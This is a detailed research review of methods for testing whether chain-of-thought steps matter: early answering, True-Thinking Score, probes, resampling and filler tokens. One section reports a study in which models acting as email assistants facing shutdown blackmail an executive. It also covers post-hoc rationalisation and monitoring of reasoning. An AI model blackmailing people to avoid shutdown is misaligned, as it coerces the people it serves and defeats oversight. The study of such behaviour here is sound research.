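A model might write a chain of ten calculations, each using the previous result, when it can do at most two without writing them down. After the first step, nine calculations remain, so the final answer has a probability near zero whether the first result is right or wrong. The same is true through step 7, so steps 1 to 7 all score about zero. By this measure 70% of the chain is "decorative", although every step was needed and an error in any of those seven would have carried through to the answer.

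This blind spot would produce several of the patterns in the data. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, and Thinking Machines found that the last steps before the answer consistently score highest. Most of the low-scoring steps in the paper are intermediate calculations, the kind of step that would affect the answer through later steps. None of this proves that the model used those calculations, but the score doesn't distinguish the ones it used from the ones it didn't.

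On a harder problem, the model needs more steps before it can reach the answer, so the blind spot would make more steps score zero even if the model used them all. This undermines an argument by Zhao and colleagues on LessWrong, who cite the many decorative steps even in AIME chains as evidence that harder problems don't make reasoning more faithful.

A similar floor affects Thinking Machines' figures, because its replication tracks the probability of the correct answer instead of the model's own answer. It found scores near zero throughout the problems that a model got wrong, and suggests this is because the model "never locks onto a viable solution path". A simpler explanation is that a model heading for a wrong answer gives the correct one almost no probability, whether or not a step is altered. The three models got 30% to 42% of the problems wrong, perhaps because the replication limits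 chains to 4,096 tokens. If the overall shares include those problems, as they seem to, they overstate how many steps are idle.

Late steps can score zero for the opposite reason, because the earlier steps already contain the answer. Altering those steps is meant to remove it, but this fails when the answer contains no numbers. In the paper's example of a decorative check, the model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then verifies the result. Altering the check changes the model's confidence by less than one part in a billion, even when the earlier steps are altered too. But those earlier steps end in "cot x", which has no digits to change, so the model could still read its answer there.

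"Decorative" is therefore too strong a word for a step with a low score. The score shows only that changing the step would not have altered the model's answer if it had to stop there. Testing whether an early step mattered requires letting the model continue reasoning after the change, as resampling does.

### Pruning and steering by the score

When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains on MATH problems, the model kept most of its accuracy until about half the steps were gone. Deleting the highest-scoring steps first lowered accuracy quickly. The score clearly separates the steps needed for a finished answer from the rest. But a sentence such as S4, which states the answer, will score high because the model copies from it, and Nikankin and colleagues found that many chains fail without such sentences. These results may therefore largely reflect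 whether a written answer was kept. Zhao and colleagues don't compare their method with random deletion.

They also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own pruned chains. According to the abstract, this shortened its reasoning by 66%, but the paper's results give a different figure.

| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88 | 732 | 76 | 349 |
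| Concise chains the model wrote itself | 79 | 496 | 79 | 324 |
| Pruned by True-Thinking Score | 88 | 488 | 87 | 279 |

Going from 732 tokens to 488 is a cut of one third, and the 66% is roughly the share that remains. On GSM8K, the cut is one fifth. The training still didn't reduce the model's accuracy on MATH, while training on concise chains of almost the same length lowered it by nine points.

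The paper includes a steering experiment, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it reads or writes. Zhao and colleagues took the average activations at the end of steps scoring at least 0.9, subtracted the average for steps scoring zero, and called the result the TrueThinking direction. They tested it on altered steps in two ways. In the first test, the model had answered correctly despite the altered step, and they added the direction to see whether the answer became wrong. In the second, the altered step had led the model to a wrong answer, and they subtracted the direction to see whether the answer became correct. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed at the best layer, for this direction and for a random vector of the same size. AMC is another American mathematics contest.

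| Model and test | Follow the step: random | TrueThinking | Ignore the step: random | TrueThinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-7B, AMC | 4.0 | 55.0 | 26.9 | 55.7 |
| R1-7B, AIME | 1.5 | 55.5 | 21.4 | 53.6 |
| R1-8B, AMC | 3.5 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 35.3 |
| R1-8B, MATH | 5.0 | 14.0 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME | 6.5 | 39.0 | 76.5 | 91.2 |

The effect is large for R1-7B, and the direction extracted from AMC also works on other benchmarks. The effect is much weaker for R1-8B, which is built on Meta's Llama. Random vectors also make models recover surprisingly often, so a good part of the recovery does not depend on the extracted direction. The first test counts any wrong answer as a success, not only the one that the altered numbers imply, so some of the changed answers may result from damage rather than renewed attention to the step.

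Steering along the direction raised attention to the step by 193% on average. This fits the paper's interpretation that the direction controls whether the model thinks a step through. It also fits a simpler interpretation, that the direction marks text as an answer to copy, which is plausible if the highest-scoring steps mostly state the answer.

In the most informative cases, the model had written a correct check but followed an earlier error. Adding the direction to the check recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these cases. The check's content was already available to the model, and whether the model used it depended on its activations at the time.

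### The commitment boundary

Early answering leaves the steps unaltered. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied it to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B after every sentence, and recorded the model's confidence, p_i, after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

i* = argmax_i (p_i − p_{i−1})

They kept a chain only if the model failed to answer correctly without it and the full chain raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5.

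The evidence that commitment is sudden is the size of the largest rise in confidence. The existence of a largest rise doesn't show this, because every chain has one. In 3,119 chains by gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly near its starting or final level.

On average, the boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4's chains, depending on the test, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a similar result for five reasoning models, which wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after the forced answer first matched the final one. However, a first match is a loose standard, because a model guessing among four options has a one in four chance of matching at any given step and may change its answer afterwards.

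Scalena and colleagues conclude that in most chains "a single sentence" takes the model from having no answer to its final answer. This is true of the forced answer, but the reasoning may have been gradual. In the chain of ten calculations, the answer's probability would jump at step 8, when the model can do the last two calculations without writing them out. The commitment boundary would therefore attribute to step 8 the work done in steps 1 to 7. The True-Thinking Score has the same limitation.

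*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a different method. It lets the model continue many times from each point in its reasoning and counts how often it ends at a given answer. When a thinking model went wrong, the share of continuations ending at the wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of cases, more than twice as often as it rose suddenly. This doesn't contradict the jumps that Scalena and colleagues found, because it concerns wrong answers and comes from a different experiment. But it suggests that the path to an answer can look smoother when the model is allowed to keep reasoning.

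In many chains, the model's answer actually changes before the boundary. When forced to answer early, gpt-oss-20b often gave a different answer from its final one, with an average confidence of 0.69. MATH-500 chains with at least one such guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Openings such as "wait" and "but" are about as common after the boundary as before it, so the wording doesn't reveal which side a sentence is on.

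### Whether the tail has any influence

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies a process without affecting it. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 chains by up to 5 in either direction and counted how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
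| 20% | 61% unchanged | 95% unchanged |
| 50% | 27% unchanged | 72% unchanged |

The two columns come from different kinds of prompt. For the first, the model read only the text up to the boundary, with errors in it, so it had no sound text to rely on. For the second, it read the whole chain with errors only in the tail, so it still had an intact opening that was enough to give the answer. A fairer comparison would put the errors before the boundary and keep the tail intact. If the tail repeats the working or the answer, the model might recover many of the answers lost in the first column.

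The second column is also evidence that the tail influences the answer. When half the numbers in the tail were altered, 28% of answers changed, even though the intact opening alone always gave the original answer. In those runs, the altered tail must have overridden the opening. A contradictory tail may override the opening more often than this figure suggests, because changing half the numbers will often leave a correct statement of the answer somewhere in the text.

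The truncation results do show that the tail, as the model wrote it, agreed with the answer the model already had and didn't change it. The corrupted tails show that it could have changed the answer if it had disagreed. In this respect the tail resembles a check that passes, which leaves the answer as it was but could have changed it by failing. Scalena and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section, where they warn against reading the tail as useless and suggest that it may calibrate the model's confidence or help with later turns in a conversation.

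Their account of late steps also conflicts with the True-Thinking Score, which tends to be highest near the end of the chain. The score's second difference probably explains much of the conflict. When the earlier text contains errors, a late step that restates the right result can restore the answer. That step can then count as "true thinking" even if it changed nothing in the original run and is epiphenomenal by the other measure.

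Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to recognise the boundary from activations, so that a model can stop there. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first signal saved 39% of its tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, stopping early lowered accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of tokens. At least some of these losses occur because the probes fire too early, which is a practical problem but little evidence about the tail itself.

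### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what a model could answer at each point with what its text had revealed. They used DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice tests: a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. At points throughout each chain, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

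- A probe read the activations for all the text so far.
- Early answering forced the model to choose an option.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and judged which option the author was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text monitor could identify the model's choice. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model continues to write as if working towards an answer it already holds with confidence. In one of their examples, R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned one option a probability above 90% before the chain began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

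To measure this, they fit a curve to each method's accuracy over the length of the chain and average the difference between the slopes.

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

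A slope averaged over the whole chain is the total rise, so 0.417 means that the monitor's accuracy rose about 42 percentage points more than the probe's. The measure therefore tracks how far the monitor catches up. If a probe stayed 40 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the measure would be zero, even though the text would never have revealed the answer. The near-zero figures for R1 on GPQA-Diamond support Boppana and colleagues' interpretation only because all three methods also started at about the same level.

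The monitor's instructions probably widen the gap on MMLU, because they forbid it from solving the question and tell it to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. If a chain reviews four options fairly before choosing one, the monitor has nothing to report until the end. The gap shows that the answer was available before it appeared in the text. But "performative" also implies that the review was a pretence, and the model might have changed its answer if one of the options had turned out better than expected.

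How early a probe can read the model's answer varies with model size. Among the smaller R1 models on MMLU, the probe for the 1.5B version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain, while the largest model's answer could be read with high accuracy early on. This is as one would expect if difficulty is relative to the model, since one model can recall the answer to a question that another has to work through.

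Boppana and colleagues also looked for backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They write in the abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in chains where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but their data show a smaller difference. In R1's MMLU chains, there were 0.020 such moments per step when the probe stayed at 90% confidence or above throughout, and 0.045 in the rest. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. These moments are about twice as common when the model is less certain, so they are some evidence of uncertainty, but a single "wait" is weak evidence because confident chains also contain plenty of them.

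The evidence on timing is also unclear. In R1's MMLU chains, reconsiderations were twice as likely in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's reading as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results for gpt-oss-120b are mixed, and the trends change with the size of the window. Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local link between reconsiderations and shifts.

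### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues argue that the boundary's position depends mainly on the model family. Part of the disagreement comes from how Scalena and colleagues selected their chains. They dropped every chain where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the easy questions that produce the high figures on MMLU. The remaining questions therefore vary less in difficulty.

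Difficulty alone doesn't explain the results in *Reasoning Theater* either. Moving from MMLU to the harder GPQA-Diamond lowers the probe-based measure by 0.405 for R1 and by 0.208 for gpt-oss-120b. Switching from gpt-oss-120b to R1 changes it by only 0.018 on MMLU but by 0.215 on GPQA-Diamond, about as much as the harder test does for gpt-oss-120b. The boundary in gpt-oss-20b's chains also moves by 25 percentage points from one test to another, so the task matters there too.

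The position of the boundary also mixes how quickly a model solves a problem with how much it writes afterwards. If Gemma 4 reaches its answer after 20% of its tokens, it may have solved the problem quickly, or it may have kept writing for a long time after the answer. Training affects how much models write, so the boundary could differ between families even if the models needed the same amount of reasoning. A better test would run the same models on easy and hard questions, without dropping any, and report the number of tokens before and after the boundary separately. The evidence so far suggests that easy questions produce early answers in both of the large models tested, and that the amount of text after the answer varies considerably between families.

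### What an answer probe reads

Much of this evidence relies on probes, and a probe can predict the model's answer even if the model hasn't settled on one. Boppana and colleagues used probes that combine activations from the whole text so far. These predicted R1's MMLU answers with 88% accuracy, averaged over all points in the chain, compared with 32% for simpler probes that read one token at a time. A probe that combines activations might put together clues about the four options that the model itself hasn't yet put together. Training the same kind of probe on random labels gave results near chance, which rules out pure memorisation but not this possibility. The forced answers are useful additional evidence because they come from the model itself.

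A probe might also pick up the option that the model is about to mention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict the next candidate named in the chain and another to predict the final answer, using activations from the same positions. On a synthetic puzzle, just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 97% of the time. The second was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

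The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using the type of probe from *Reasoning Theater*. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the probe for the next option. The final-answer probe did well even before the chain had mentioned any option by its letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't simply solving the questions. This supports the finding that answers to MMLU questions are readable early. Han and colleagues can't explain the reversal, because the model, the task and the probe all changed between the two experiments.

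*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a probe can read a model's final answer before the chain begins, and that steering the model along the probe's direction changes that answer. The steered model then sometimes invents facts to support the new answer, or gives it even though it doesn't follow from the chain. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for decisions about whether to call an external tool. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the reversal in its chain. In such cases, something present before the reasoning begins can determine the outcome.

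Other information can be read from a model's activations but is harder to control this way. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that probes could read the carried digits from the activations of Olmo 3 7B as it added long numbers. But when Dalton swapped in activations from a problem with the opposite carry, none of 64 attempts produced the sum that the new carry implied. A more elaborate method, which learns which part of the activations to swap, succeeded in 12.5% of cases at best. Dalton may have swapped activations in the wrong place.

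The model may still change its answer after a confident and accurate probe reading. In another example from Boppana and colleagues, R1 had to predict what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as the model worked through the choices using the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the chain addressed the difference between the two versions, and both the chain and the probe switched to another answer. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 90% confidence would have saved the remaining tokens but returned the answer that R1 later rejected.

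## Resampling: which steps set the course of the reasoning

R1 could drop its first answer to the Python question because it was still reasoning. Early answering prevents a model from revising its answer in this way. Deleting a step from the finished chain cannot test for such a revision, because the later steps already contain whatever the deleted step led to.

A longer version of the pens chain shows the problem. Suppose the model gets the multiplication wrong and then catches the mistake:

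- S1: multiply, then subtract
- S2: 17 × 24 = 418
- S3: wait, check that product
- S4: 340 + 68 = 408
- S5: 408 − 58 = 350

If someone deletes S3 from this chain, the model still finds 408 in S4 and answers 350. But without S3, the model might never have written S4. To find out how S3 affected the reasoning, a researcher has to go back to the end of S2, let the model continue in other ways and see which answers it reaches.

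### Measuring counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues do this for every sentence in a chain:

1. They keep the text before sentence S_i and sample 100 continuations, each of which runs to a final answer.
2. They compare the first new sentence of each continuation, T_i, with S_i. An embedding model turns both sentences into vectors, and the researchers treat them as different in meaning if their cosine similarity is below 0.8.
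3. They keep only the continuations that start with a different sentence and count the answers.
4. They compare those answers with the answers from continuations that keep S_i.

The score, counterfactual importance, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

A′ is the answer when the model rewrites the sentence, and A is the answer when it keeps the sentence. The symbol ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The divergence D_KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P(a) log₂[P(a)/Q(a)] over all answers a, and it is zero when P and Q match.

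Suppose 60 of the 100 continuations from the end of S2 begin with a check much like S3, and 57 of those end in 350. The other 40 go straight to the subtraction. Ten of them end in 350 and 30 in 360. When S3 stays, 95 of 100 continuations end in 350 and five in 360. The score for S3 is then

0.25 log₂(0.25/0.95) + 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.05) = 2.45 bits.

Without the filter in step 3, the 60 continuations that made the check anyway would count as alternatives to it. The share ending in 350 would be 67% instead of 25%, and the score would fall to 0.56 bits.

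### Planning and calculation change places

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to R1-14B on ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, planning 16%, and expressions of uncertainty (including backtracking) 14%.

Calculations appeared to matter most when the researchers forced an answer after each sentence, but planning and uncertainty scored higher than calculation and recalled facts when they resampled. Resampling gave the same order in a second set of 20 chains from R1-8B.

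Both results can be right, as invented figures for the pens chain show:

| Text kept | Forced answer is 350 | Continuations ending in 350 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to S2 | 5% | 67% |
| Up to S3 | 6% | 95% |
| Up to S4 | 90% | 96% |
| Up to S5 | 99% | 99% |

Early answering identifies S4 as the important step, because the model can't give 350 until it has the right product. Resampling identifies S3, because once the model starts a check, it nearly always does the addition correctly. The results differ because early answering forces an answer from the work done so far, while resampling lets the model finish its reasoning first.

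However, the filter may exaggerate the difference. An embedding model will probably give "340 + 68 = 408" and "340 + 68 = 418" nearly identical embeddings, so the filter would discard the wrong sum as a repeat of the right one, even though that error is the alternative most likely to change the answer. This problem affects planning sentences less, since a different plan usually uses different words.

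### From 20 bits to 19

One of the problems is to find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. R1-14B used the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits and multiplied five by four to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count.

The share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model settled on 20 bits. In sentence 13 the model wrote, "maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal", and the share rose sharply. This sentence had the highest counterfactual importance in the chain. The model then calculated that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so needs 19 bits.

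Early answering misses the change of direction at sentence 13, because that sentence contains no new result that the model could use in a forced answer. Deleting the sentence would probably miss it too, since the decimal calculation would remain in the chain, and the model later repeats that calculation as a check.

Bogdan and colleagues show five alternatives that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. In the two that led to the correct answer, 19, the model proposed converting the number to decimal or converting it "step by step". In one of the three that failed, it noted that the first digit is 0110 in binary, which shows the crucial zero. A reader judging from the text alone might well have picked that one as the most promising.

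Sentence 13 didn't determine the final answer either. The model reached 19 in sentence 41, wrote that this conflicted with 20, and redid the arithmetic, but it still hadn't settled on an answer in sentence 71. The continuations didn't all end in 19 until after sentence 73.

### Attention gives another ranking

Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to look for important sentences. Each layer has several attention heads, which process the preceding text in parallel. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, focus attention from many later sentences on a few earlier ones. They scored each sentence by the attention it received through these heads, ignoring attention from the four sentences immediately after it.

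Their other internal measure is attention suppression. They block later text from attending to one sentence and record how much the model's token probabilities change in each later sentence. In the base-16 chain, this linked the doubt in sentence 12 to the discrepancy the model noticed in sentence 43 and to its explanation in sentence 66.

Receiver-head scores correlate only weakly with a sentence's effect on later sentences. The average rank correlation was 0.22 with the effect measured by resampling and 0.19 with the effect measured by attention suppression. The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 chains, so the agreement is real, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. Neither figure shows how well attention predicts a sentence's effect on the answer.

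Self-checks, for example, receive a lot of attention from later sentences but have low counterfactual importance. Both results make sense for a check that passes, since the model may refer back to it even though it didn't change the answer.

Receiver heads contribute to the reasoning. When the researchers disabled 512 of R1-14B's 1,920 attention heads, choosing the strongest receiver heads, its accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28%. Disabling 512 other heads, matched by layer as far as possible, lowered it to 37%, so most of the drop came from losing about a quarter of the heads, regardless of which ones.

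Distance also distorts these measures, because a sentence tends to affect its neighbours more than distant text. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) corrects for this when masking one sentence at a time. It counts a later sentence as dependent on the masked one only if the effect is at least eight times the average for pairs of sentences the same distance apart. But masking, like deletion, leaves the later text in place. If S3 is masked in the pens chain, the model can still read the addition that S3 led to.

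Resampling can measure links between sentences without this problem, by comparing how often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is kept and when the model rewrites it. In one incorrect chain, R1-14B had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It miscounted the 4s in the units place as 48 instead of 49, so it calculated a difference of 89 instead of 90. That calculation raised the probability of six later sentences of doubt or checking by 16 to 28 percentage points each, but the answer was still wrong. A calculation can therefore strongly affect what the model writes next even if that text doesn't change the answer, and a single ranking of steps can't show both facts.

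### Steps that come back

A model may write a removed step again a few sentences later. In the pens chain, some of the 40 continuations that skipped S3 still reached 350, presumably because the model checked the product later. The counterfactual importance of S3 then measures only the difference between checking the product at S3 and perhaps checking it later.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how hard a sentence is to remove. They resample from its position and look for the closest match in the new continuation. If the match is close enough, they resample from there, and they repeat this until the idea stays away. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. A second score, counterfactual++, uses only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence ever reappears:

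importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

They tested these scores in a scenario where a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four models, up to DeepSeek-R1-0528, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and scored only 0.001 to 0.003 on counterfactual++. Sentences about planning the blackmail scored higher.

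The result for planning follows partly from how the score is defined. A continuation that never includes a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat. Counterfactual++ selects continuations by what they contain later on, so it also selects for the outcome it is supposed to explain. In the pens chain, continuations in which the model never checks the product would include nearly all the failures, whatever caused the model not to check. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, because this kind of selection would tend to raise a score. Inserting self-preservation sentences into the chains also had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail.

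### Edits the model would not have written

Scalena and colleagues tested the end of a chain by altering numbers, and the model might never have written the altered numbers itself. Macar and colleagues call such outside edits off-policy. An on-policy edit is one the model could plausibly have produced at that point. To make one, Macar and colleagues sample many possible next sentences and choose one with the meaning they want, such as doubt about the plan.

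In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns barely changed the rate of blackmail. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The researchers classified how the model reacted in the text just after the inserted sentence. This table leaves out the cases where the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
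| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail chains, the model changed its plan almost as often after a handwritten sentence as after an on-policy one, so its immediate reaction doesn't explain the large difference in outcomes. In mathematics, it ignored handwritten sentences least often, and Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Their warning about handwritten edits therefore applies mainly to decisions and counts less against tests that alter numbers in mathematical chains.

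The handwritten and on-policy sentences also differed in content. A typical handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while an on-policy one, "However, that's speculative", responded to a specific idea about a passcode. The on-policy sentence may work better because it makes a relevant objection, which someone who knew the context could have written by hand.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* combines the two approaches by replacing a step with a corrupted one and letting the model rewrite everything after it. A step scores highly if the corruption repeatedly turns a correct answer into a wrong one. On ten questions, the average score was 0.41 for the original steps and 0.88 for those left after pruning, which suggests that the models could often still reach the correct answer when a step that pruning removed was corrupted.

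### Other models and subjects

Later studies support the importance of uncertainty more consistently than the low rank of calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses a signed score, the advantage, instead of a divergence. If V is the probability of reaching the original answer from a given point in the chain, the advantage of a step is

A = V(after the step) − V(before the step).

Unlike counterfactual importance, the sign shows whether a step leads towards the answer or away from it. The divergence can also be large merely because one wrong answer replaces another.

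The study estimated V from 50 continuations at each step, for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It counted a step as consequential if the probability changed by more than 10 percentage points with at least 95% confidence. Only about 2% of the steps in the 1.7B model's ordinary chains qualified, and even fewer did in its thinking mode.

In correct chains from the thinking mode, calculation and uncertainty steps were the most likely to be consequential. This matches Bogdan and colleagues' findings for uncertainty steps but not for calculation steps. A 1.7B model probably makes more arithmetic slips than R1-14B, so getting a sum right would matter more to its success. The study also compares all continuations without a similarity filter, so slips count toward its scores. Either difference could explain the mismatch on calculation, and computing both scores on the same chains would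 help separate them.

It is hard to tell from a step's wording whether it is consequential. In one geometry problem, a step suggesting an error in "the problem setup" changed nothing. A later step suggesting an error in the coordinates of point A raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%, because it exposed a wrong sign. Of four language models tested at identifying the consequential steps from the text, the best scored about one-ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the estimates.

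The kind of step that matters may also depend on the subject. In the blackmail scenario, every kind of sentence had roughly the same ordinary counterfactual importance, and planning sentences stood out only under counterfactual++. The evidence that planning matters more than calculation is therefore strongest for mathematics, where it comes from two models in the same family. No study here has reproduced the result on a much larger model.

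A step that changes the course of the reasoning doesn't necessarily improve it. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for chains in which the model signalled a change of mind and substantially revised its plan. These made up about 1% to a few percent of chains from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and they were usually less accurate than the other chains. But models probably change plans most often on problems they are already getting wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that the changes did harm. Resampling from just before each change would show whether they did.

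### When a needed step scores zero

Resampling can miss necessary steps. If a model solves the pens problem in every continuation, no step changes the distribution of answers, so every step scores zero, even though the model may still need to write the multiplication each time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Working out one part of the expression is necessary but has no advantage, because the model was certain to do it.

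The study also found that, with thinking mode on, the share of chains with a high probability of success from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. It describes these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But this probability is measured by letting the model write out its reasoning, so a high value shows that the model reliably solves the problem by reasoning, not that it already has the answer.

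A step's score also includes the effects of everything it leads to. In the pens chain, S3 raises the share of continuations ending in 350 from 67% to 95%, and the addition in S4 raises it by only one more point. Advantages along a chain add up to the total change from start to finish, but most of the credit goes to whichever step first makes success likely. Here, S3 gets credit for a correction that S4 carries out. A developer who kept only the high-scoring steps would keep S3, which says "wait, check that product", but delete S4, which works out the corrected product.

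### The cost, and cheaper substitutes

At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences requires 14,400 continuations. If each is half as long as the original chain of 4,200 tokens, scoring that one chain takes about 30 million tokens. The estimates are still rough. With 40 usable alternatives, as for S3, the 25% that end in 350 has a standard error of about seven percentage points. For the final subtraction, perhaps three of 100 continuations would differ in meaning, which is too few for a reliable score. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores vary a lot when there are fewer than ten such continuations.

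Noise also tends to raise the scores, because a divergence can't be negative. This should inflate the scores of calculations most, since the model usually writes the same calculation again when resampled, which leaves few alternatives to estimate the score from. Noise therefore can't explain why planning scored higher.

Macar and colleagues studied 500 chains for each version of a résumé that Qwen3-8B was judging. They reduced the computation per chain by resampling only once from each sentence, then averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. The smaller effects may be noise. "The candidate is John Smith" changed the acceptance rate by between −2.6 and +1.5 percentage points, depending on the résumé, and many of the effects listed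 as the strongest are no larger.

Other methods avoid most of the sampling. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues) estimates how each part of a chain affects the probability of later parts, using a number of passes proportional to the number of parts. It works on a single existing chain, so it doesn't show what the model would have written instead. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) looks for turning points where entropy is high, the two likeliest tokens are close in probability, and the model's predictions differ before and after. These criteria are a reasonable way to decide where to resample.

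*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains probes to predict resampling scores from the model's activations, which takes far less computation than resampling once the probes are trained. It argues that their success suggests the scores reflect the model's computation and are not artifacts of the measurement. That doesn't follow if the probes are only recognising the type of sentence. Bogdan and colleagues could already identify the eight types from R1-14B's activations fairly well, and the types differ in average importance. A stricter test would check whether a probe can distinguish between sentences of the same type, such as the two suspected errors in the geometry problem.

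## Whether the written steps describe the computation

Showing that a model used a step's tokens does not show that the step accurately describes what the model did. For example, resampling can show that the step "wait, check that product" changed the outcome of the reasoning, but not that the model then checked anything.

The model can use a step that doesn't accurately describe its computation, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that S2 of the short pens chain read "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408", but the model had simply recalled that 17 × 24 is 408. S4 takes its 408 from S2, so the model used S2 even though it describes a method the model didn't follow. Conversely, the model might add 340 and 68 while writing S3 but then take the 408 in S4 from S2. S3 would then describe the computation accurately, but the model wouldn't use it.

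### Dots in place of words

A model can benefit from text that has no meaning. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can be placed between the question and the answer instead of a chain of thought. The model makes extra passes through its layers to process them, but a reader learns nothing from them. However, when Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023, the dots didn't help.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that the standard design doesn't rule out a benefit. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit strings, and the model must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries:

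x_i + x_j + x_k = 0 (mod 10)

With 12 strings of three digits each, a model that answered immediately got 66% right, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. A model that wrote dots before answering got 100% right.

Pfau and colleagues explain how this could work. At each dot, one layer adds a pair of strings, and the next layer checks for a third string that brings the total to zero. The model then checks whether there was a match at any dot. The computation at each dot doesn't depend on the results at other dots, so the dots can be processed in parallel.

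When trained with dots alone, the model did no better than one that answered immediately. It succeeded when half the training examples contained written chains that listed the sums of the pairs. When trained with written chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, it failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs.

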